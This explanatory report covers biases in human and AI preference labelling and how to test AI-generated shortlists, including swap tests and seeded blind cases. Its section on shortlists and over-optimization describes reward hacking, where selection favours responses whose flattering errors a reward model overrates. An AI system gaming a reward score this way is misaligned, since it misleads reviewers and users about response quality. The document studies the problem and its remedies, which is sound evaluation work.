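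AI judges, language models that compare responses in place of people, are often sensitive to the order of the responses. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four of them on 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts. These figures aren't comparable with the human ones, because a judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict half the time. They also provide no evidence about human labelers, so developers need to check AI judges and human labelers separately.

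### Length, style and tone

In the Arena data, length mattered far more than position. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time. They also had an AI judge score the accuracy of each response from 0 to 10. For an average user, a perfect response beats one that scores 7 only 57% of the time. By the same estimates, the response that scores 7 would win slightly more than half the time if it were one standard deviation longer. Voters did notice serious errors, and 73% of the time they preferred a response that scored 7 to one that scored 3.

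A confident tone did not make responses more likely to win in these data. With accuracy, length and other features held constant, responses that an AI classifier labeled as assertive won about 49% of the time against those without that feature, and tentative ones won about 48%. Individual tastes varied much more than these averages suggest, and about 45% of users would prefer the assertive response. The win rates are averages over all kinds of prompts, so a confident explanation could still mislead people who can't check the answer.

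Zilinskas and colleagues estimated the effects of several features together in the French data. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature raised the odds of winning, and what that means for two evenly matched responses.

| Feature | Increase in odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | 8.3% | 52.0% |

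The length effect looks smaller than on Arena, but the two studies measured length differently and controlled for different things. The features also tend to occur together. Bold text raised the odds by 27% when the researchers considered it without the other features. In the full model, its effect was much smaller in conversations with several exchanges (3.1%) than in those with one (15.8%), though people who continue a conversation may differ in other ways.

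Neither study varied style while keeping the content fixed, so a response may have won because it was better organized, not because bold text swayed people. Adjusting for style could then remove information about quality. Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the arena's ranking for formatting and compared it with seven tests of ability. The adjusted ranking matched each test slightly less well than the original, although the differences could all be due to chance.

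Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, found that people asking a chatbot for code preferred shorter explanations, whereas AI judges preferred longer ones. Asking people about their priorities may not reveal their preferences about length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the most weight in people's ratings, but the survey of their priorities hadn't included it.

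### Ties and "both bad"

The Bradley-Terry model requires a winner, but people may think two responses are equally good or equally useless. Projects handle these cases differently. HelpSteer2-Preference has no tie option, because its designers wanted labelers to look harder for differences. Zilinskas and colleagues drop ties. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) drops "both bad" votes. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a test of AI-built games, counts both ties and "both bad" votes as half a win for each side.

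Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 40 prefer A, 25 prefer B, 17 call it a tie and 18 say both are bad.

| Treatment | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| Drop ties and "both bad" | 61.5% |
| Count ties as half a win, drop "both bad" | 59.1% |
| Count both as half a win | 57.5% |

All three omit that 18 people would have rejected both responses. Fradkin and colleagues keep this information by treating "both bad" as a third option with its own score. Each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to e raised to its score. The table gives "both bad" a score of 0 and compares a good pair with a poor one.

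| Scores of A and B | Choose A | Choose B | "Both bad" | A's share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 62% |
| −1.0 and −1.5 | 23.1% | 14.0% | 62.9% | 62% |

A reward model trained only on which response won would learn only the gaps between scores, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the predictions. It can rank a list, but its score doesn't establish whether the top response is good enough to use. HelpSteer3 removes every pair that any labeler marked as having no valid response, so reward models trained on the remaining pairs have no examples of such rejections.

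A drawback of "both bad" votes is that people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote.

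Developers can therefore compare old and new choices between two responses more safely than they can compare old and new rejections. To compare rejections, they can keep showing people the same few pairs and subtract any change in how often people reject them. Chen and colleagues tested this correction by estimating the drift from other models' pairs, and it reduced a model's average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

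### When a reward model picks the shortlist

A system can generate hundreds of responses and show a person the few that a reward model scores highest. At first, generating more responses makes the shortlist more likely to include a good one, but a response can also score highly because the reward model overrates it. The more responses the system generates, the more likely it is to produce one with an error that the reward model scores as a strength.

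Reward models choose the wrong response often enough to matter. The best ones in *HelpSteer3-Preference* chose the right response in 82.4% of comparisons on one test and 73.7% on another. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that scores can also change substantially when only the wording changes.

Suppose that 20% of a system's responses are good, 1% are bad but contain a flattering error, and the rest are plainly bad. The reward model scores the responses with flattering errors highest, then the good responses, then the others. A reviewer sees the top four. An independent reviewer recognizes a good response whenever the list has one. A like-minded reviewer is fooled by the errors that the reward model scores highly.

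| Responses generated (n) | Flattering errors on the list (average) | Independent reviewer right | Like-minded reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 59% | 57% |
| 16 | 0.2 | 97% | 83% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 98% | 37% |
| 400 | 3.2 | 43% | 2% |

The reviewer who shares the reward model's preferences is right exactly as often as the model's first pick, so showing them four responses doesn't improve their accuracy. The independent reviewer corrects the reward model's mistakes until every response on the list is flattering but wrong, at which point even a perfect judge can only reject the whole list.

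Real reviewers fall between these extremes, but there is reason to expect them to share some errors with the reward model, because it learned from people's choices. If labelers overvalued length, the reward model will favor long responses, and a reviewer who also overvalues length will like the ones it selects.

If scoring errors follow a bell curve, as in the earlier formula for variety, the true quality of the chosen response keeps rising as more responses are generated, though more slowly than its score. Quality eventually falls if very large errors are more common than very good responses, as in the example.

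Two simple remedies are to generate fewer responses and to rely less on the highest scores. With n = 400, the top quarter of responses would typically contain 80 good ones, 4 flattering errors and 16 plainly bad ones. If the system showed four of these at random, the independent reviewer would be right almost every time and the like-minded reviewer about 85% of the time. Sampling from the top quarter works here because the flattering errors are rare and concentrated at the very top.

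### Recent experiments on over-optimization

Researchers call the problem over-optimization or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting more and more strongly on an imperfect score must reduce true quality, and proposes a way to find the right selection strength. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. The paper's alternative method lowers the scores of responses unlike those the reward model normally handles, and with this method quality kept improving as n grew. However, it can also reject a response that is unusual because it is excellent.

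In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge methods by how often the selected response would win a comparison, rather than by its average quality. They find that best-of-n is still vulnerable by this measure, and propose a variant that they prove is not.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an experiment with robot-control models in which a program chose at random from 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. Compared with always taking the top score, this raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% and reduced safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gain was modest, and the best amount of randomness depended on the kind of error in the scores.

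In all of this work, a program makes the final choice. It is still unknown whether people would catch the errors that survive this filtering. That will depend on how many of the reward model's errors they would also make.

### What a person's own choice adds

Even a reward model that never overrated a response would miss differences between people's tastes. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a choice among ten responses to the same prompt, all from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Selecting by the average user's taste beat a single response 56% of the time, and selecting by the particular user's taste beat it 61% of the time. The five-point difference gives a rough idea of what people could add by choosing for themselves, since they know their own taste. The simulation used the same estimated preferences to select the responses and to score the results, so it can't show over-optimization and probably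 overstates both win rates.

When one person chooses on behalf of another, differences in taste cause errors. For each of three settings, Mittal and colleagues had annotators repeat 30 choices that programmers had made. The annotators' majority agreed with the original user on 83.3% of code completions, 70.0% of chat responses and 66.7% of requested edits. A reviewer who disagrees with the user about an edit may not have made a mistake, so agreement with another person's preference is a poor substitute for running the code.

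### AI critiques and ratings for labelers

Labelers can miss errors in long or technical responses, and an AI can help by pointing them out. OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) with a model that critiqued AI-generated code. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. But the critic's imaginary bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

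In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues studied people checking facts in AI responses. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. The study did not test labelers choosing the better of two responses, so applying its results to preference labels is an inference.

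A gain in average accuracy can hide over-reliance on the AI. Suppose labelers working alone choose the better response 75% of the time, and an AI rating is right 85% of the time. If labelers accept 95% of the right ratings and overrule 30% of the wrong ones, their accuracy is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 85.3%. That is about ten points higher than when they work alone but almost the same as the AI's own accuracy, and, as with suggested labels, their judgments are less independent.

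For matters of taste, an AI rating may not be accurate enough to help. Mittal and colleagues tested 13 AI judges on code completions. The best judge matched users' choices about 61% of the time, compared with 83% for the majority choice of human labelers. Labelers who followed such ratings would probably have predicted users' choices less well than they did unaided, although the judges date from 2025 or earlier and the human figure rests on only 30 examples.

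HelpSteer3's rules avoid the problem by forbidding labelers to use language models, while encouraging them to search the internet. A less strict procedure would record labelers' own choices first, as with suggested labels, and then show them evidence they can check, such as a failing test or a source that contradicts a claim. It would be better not to train the critic on the same preference labels as the reward model, since the critic might then favor the same flattering errors.

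## Testing a shortlist procedure before relying on it

The effects of a shortlist's length, its order and the similarity of its options vary so much between tasks that an organization has to measure them on its own cases. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which part of the procedure is failing.

*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) analyzed 376 fingerprints that quality staff at a Houston crime laboratory had secretly added to 144 cases. When the right person was in the database, the candidate list included that person in only 41.7% of searches. According to CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary by the research center that funded the study, examiners wrongly answered that 41% of the test prints had no match. But they missed the right print only twice when it was on the list, and they never matched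 a print to the wrong person. Nearly all the missed matches happened because the right person wasn't on the list, so retraining the examiners would have prevented few of them.

### The protocol

1. Collect cases whose answers come from a source other than the AI, and keep them out of its training data. Include hard and rare cases in roughly their real proportions.
2. Run the AI alone. This gives its first-pick accuracy, and its coverage at every list length, before anyone reviews a list.
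3. Randomly assign people to work with or without the list. Comparing the two groups shows whether the list helps people, and comparing the list group with the AI's first pick shows whether people help the AI.
4. Include answer-absent lists, which show how often people accept a wrong candidate when they should reject them all. If the AI produces too few, remove the right answer from some lists and add the AI's next candidate.
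5. Show some lists in the AI's order and others in random order. On the random lists, extra picks in first place are due to position. The difference between the two displays shows what the AI's ranking adds.
6. Give different people short and long lists for the same case, and lists with similar and varied wrong candidates. Comparing different cases would confuse the effect of the list with the difficulty of the case.
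7. Show some lists to the same person again, in a different order. This measures how much of a person's choice depends on order.

The third step sets a high standard when the AI is accurate. In the experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, for example, people were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the AI's first pick was right 84.8% of the time.

Test lists that omit the correct answer matter even if overall accuracy looks fine. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much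 as those working alone. Knowledge of such puzzles made people better at the task but did not stop the recommendations from reducing the evidence they needed.

### Swap tests

In a swap test, a person judges the same two candidates in both orders. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) gives a simple way to separate the effect of content from that of order. Suppose a reviewer rates two responses on a scale from −3 (the second is much better) to 3 (the first is much better). The rating is 2 when A comes first and −1 when B comes first. Then

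content = ½ × (2 − (−1)) = 1.5

order = ½ × (2 + (−1)) = 0.5.

The reviewer prefers A by 1.5 points and favors the first position by 0.5. The paper used this method on a program that scored replies. The researchers had always put the preferred reply first when testing the program, which hid its bias toward the first position. When they swapped the replies, accuracy fell to 19.2%.

People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases overall, 74% when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. A swap test therefore needs some repeats in the original order as a baseline. If 80% of choices stay the same when the order is repeated and 70% when it changes, order probably accounts for the 10-point difference.

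The direction of the reversals also helps distinguish position bias from inconsistency. Someone who is only inconsistent will pick the first-listed option both times about as often as the second-listed option both times. If they pick the first-listed option both times for 12 of 100 pairs, and the second-listed option both times for only 2, position bias is the likelier explanation.

*mimeo* (2026) points out that ties make consistency harder to interpret. A reviewer who answered at random but called 90% of pairs ties would give the same answer twice about 82% of the time. Without ties, the figure would be 50%.

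Testers can include these checks in an ordinary session. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of responses. Each person saw three pairs again at least 12 items later, with the two responses swapped, and also saw two pairs of identical responses as an attention check. No repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, and 46 of the 48 ratings of identical pairs were the maximum. These were ratings of similarity, so they don't show whether order would have affected a choice between the responses.

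The order of the options has to be randomized before people choose. Shuffling stored pairs afterward splits the choices evenly between the two positions, however biased people were toward one of them. This may explain the almost exactly even split reported in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026).

### When nobody knows the right answer

Some tasks, such as choosing the best summary, have no answer key. Testers can instead ask a panel of experts to judge each case without seeing the AI's ranking or each other's answers. This prevents the experts from copying the AI, but they may still misread the task in the same way. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) warns of this problem, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers.

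Panel members can disagree for several reasons. Harvey and colleagues distinguish careless mistakes from unclear instructions, cases that lack the necessary information, and questions that depend on personal values. More training might reduce the mistakes, but it can't supply missing information. Testers should set aside the cases that lack information and report how many there were, since leaving them out without saying so would make the procedure look more reliable than it is.

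Another option is to wait for outcomes. For example, a software team can check whether a patch caused a failure within three months. But outcomes usually show only whether the chosen candidate worked. If a reviewer rejects four patches, nobody learns whether one of them would have fixed the bug unless the team tests a random sample of rejected patches. The organization may also have replaced the AI by the time the results arrive.

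Repeating a choice or swapping the order of the options requires no answer key. These checks are also rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported whether labelers agreed with their own earlier answers. The checks can reveal unreliable choices, but they can't show that consistent choices are right, because a reviewer who always picks the longest response will pass every swap test.

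### How many choices a test needs

Suppose testers want an 80% chance of detecting a position bias at the usual 5% significance level. If each choice is independent, the number they need is approximately

n = 1.96 ÷ d²,

where d is the distance between the favored position's true share and 50%. The 1.96 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25, where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

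| Split between two positions | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 200 |
| 55% to 45% | 780 |
| 52.5% to 47.5% | 3,100 |
| 51% to 49% | 19,600 |

Fewer than 20 choices would be enough to detect a bias as large as the one in Copilot Arena, where users took the top completion 86% of the time. In *CriterAlign* (2026), people chose the first response in 45.0% of comparisons and the second in 43.4%, and called the rest ties. Detecting a true difference that small would take about 24,000 choices, not counting ties. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no position bias among people comparing responses (p = 0.593), but such a result rules out a small bias only if the sample is large.

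Choices by the same person aren't fully independent, because one reviewer may always favor the option on the left and another the option on the right. To allow for this, testers multiply the required number of choices, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's choices. With 100 choices per person and a correlation of only 0.02, the required number rises from 3,100 to about 9,300. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than asking the same people for more choices.

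Comparing two displays also takes large samples. Each display needs about 1,250 lists that contain the right answer to detect a rise in the pick rate from 70% to 75%, and about 390 lists that lack it to detect a fall in wrong picks from 50% to 40%. If only one list in ten lacks the right answer, getting those 390 means running 3,900 ordinary cases per display or creating such lists on purpose.

A sample-size calculation should use the measure that will decide the question. Stewart and Kukucka calculated that they needed 116 people to detect a medium-sized effect on similarity ratings, which every participant gave for all three faces. The same sample was much less likely to detect an effect on which face people picked, because each person picked at most one.

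### A worked example with invented data

The numbers in this example are invented. For each invoice, a company's AI lists six purchase orders that might match, and a clerk picks one or rejects the list. Each invoice has exactly one correct order.

The company tests the procedure on 1,000 old invoices. The AI's first pick is right for 560 of them, and the right order is on the list for 800, so coverage is 80%. By the break-even rule, clerks must pick the right order from more than 70% of those 800 lists to beat the AI's first pick. Some clerks see each list ranked, and others see it shuffled.

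| Lists | Order | Right picks | Wrong picks | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with the right order | Ranked | 552 | 184 | 64 |
| 800 with the right order | Shuffled | 512 | 160 | 128 |
| 200 without it | Ranked | None possible | 160 | 40 |
| 200 without it | Shuffled | None possible | 108 | 92 |

The pick rate is 69% with ranked lists and 64% with shuffled ones, both short of 70%. When the correct answer isn't on the list, clerks make a wrong pick 80% of the time with the ranking and 54% of the time without it.

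The ranking explains most of these extra wrong picks. On the 200 lists that didn't contain the right answer, clerks picked the AI's top candidate 100 times when the lists were ranked and 24 times when they were shuffled. Position by itself had little effect. On the shuffled lists, 20 of the 108 wrong picks were the first candidate listed, close to the 18 expected by chance.

The shuffled lists also allow an estimate of detection and guessing under the two-high-threshold model, assuming that no candidate stands out.

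1. One guess in six lands on the right order, so the 160 wrong picks are five-sixths of all guesses. That makes 192 guesses.
2. Clerks also rejected 128 of these lists, so they failed to detect the right order in 192 + 128 = 320 of the 800.
3. The detection probability is therefore 480 ÷ 800 = 0.60, and the guessing probability is 192 ÷ 320 = 0.60.

If these probabilities stayed the same with three candidates, the pick rate would be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 3 = 68%. The AI's top three include the right order for 750 invoices, so clerks would pick the right order for 510 of them, almost as many as with six candidates.

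To choose a procedure, the company also needs to know how long mistakes take to fix. Suppose a wrong match takes 60 minutes to undo, and a specialist needs 10 minutes to resolve each rejected invoice. A clerk spends 3 minutes on a list of six, 1.5 minutes on a list of three, and 8 minutes searching without a list. The last column shows the total time for 1,000 invoices, including clerks' and specialists' work and undoing wrong matches.

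| Procedure | Right | Wrong | Rejected | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first pick | 560 | 440 | 0 | 440 |
| Clerk without a list | 450 | 300 | 250 | 475 |
| Six candidates, ranked | 552 | 344 | 104 | 411 |
| Six candidates, shuffled | 512 | 268 | 220 | 355 |
| Three candidates, shuffled (predicted) | 510 | 255 | 235 | 319 |

The company should keep the clerks, shuffle the list and cut it to three candidates, because wrong matches take time to undo. If it counted only right matches, it would drop the clerks. Dropping them would be the better choice only if undoing a wrong match took less than about 21 minutes.

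The last row is a prediction, so the company should test it before changing the procedure. In lineup experiments, detection and guessing both changed with the number of faces. The company should also test letting the AI reject invoices when its confidence is low, because that might cost less than any procedure in the table.

### From symptom to likely cause

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table suggests what to check first.

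| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy but a high pick rate | The AI leaves the right answer off the list | Coverage with a longer list or a larger pool |
| High agreement but low accuracy | People copy the same suggestion or misread the task in the same way | Answers from people who haven't seen the AI's output |
| Picks gather at rank 1 whatever stands there | People trust the ranking or stop reading early | Shuffled lists, and time spent on lower candidates |
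| Picks follow one kind of candidate wherever it stands | Length, formatting or tone attracts people | The same content in a uniform format |
| More right picks, but also more wrong picks on answer-absent lists | People have become readier to choose | Instructions, the effort of rejecting, and how often lists contain the answer |
| Choices change on repeats, but neither position gains | The candidates are very close or people are tired | Repeats in the original order, early and late in a session |
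| The list helps on easy cases and hurts on hard ones | Wrong candidates on hard cases are more convincing | Short and long lists for the same hard cases |
| Good results in announced tests, worse results in daily work | People take more care when they know about the test | Hidden test cases |

### Seeded cases in daily work

People may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as a reason for blind tests in crime laboratories. One solution is to hide test cases with known answers in ordinary work. Dror and colleagues, for example, placed their altered fingerprint lists in examiners' normal casework.

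The Houston forensic laboratory has a permanent program of blind tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff invent cases, disguise their handwriting and submit the evidence through the police property room. By 2018 the laboratory aimed to add test cases equal to 5% of each section's completed work. For fingerprint comparisons, the quality staff registered staff members' prints in the local database under false names.

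Analysts recognized 51 of the 901 test cases completed by the end of 2018. They noticed that some forms were too neat, and one examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar". The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test case and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. Their reports help it make later cases more realistic, but the reward also makes analysts look for tests, and the laboratory can't count the ones they notice and don't report.

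Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. But for fingerprints, the laboratory counted a missed match as satisfactory if the right print wasn't on the candidate list. That is a fair way to judge an examiner but not the whole procedure, which also depends on the database search.

Airports use a similar method, although their screeners search images instead of choosing from a list. Software adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real bags and records whether screeners notice them. Under European rules, many airports retrain screeners who find too few and require them to pass a test before returning to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport detected 88% of the added items. But when 51 screeners examined 600 of these images,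 they judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software added the item to loose belongings in a tray and 8% when it added it to a bag. If items are easier to spot in unrealistic images, the 88% overstates the share of real weapons that screeners would find.

Seeding also means that people encounter what they are looking for more often. Suppose 1 in 400 real passport applications is fraudulent and seeded frauds make up 5% of the workload. Officers then see about 21 seeded frauds for every real one. This may keep them alert, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. But the detection rate measured this way applies only while seeding continues. If an organization seeds cases for a month before launch and then stops, its officers will probably miss more frauds afterward.

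An update to the AI can also make earlier results obsolete, and even a small change can affect many cases. Gibb and Riemen calculate that for an agency searching 10,000 fingerprint marks a year, a 3-percentage-point difference in the system's accuracy affects 300 identifications.

After an update, the organization can easily rerun the AI on its old test cases to check coverage. It also needs people to judge a sample of the new lists, because the wrong candidates may have become more convincing even if coverage is the same. It should generate new lists for seeded cases too, since people shown a stored list are responding to the old AI.
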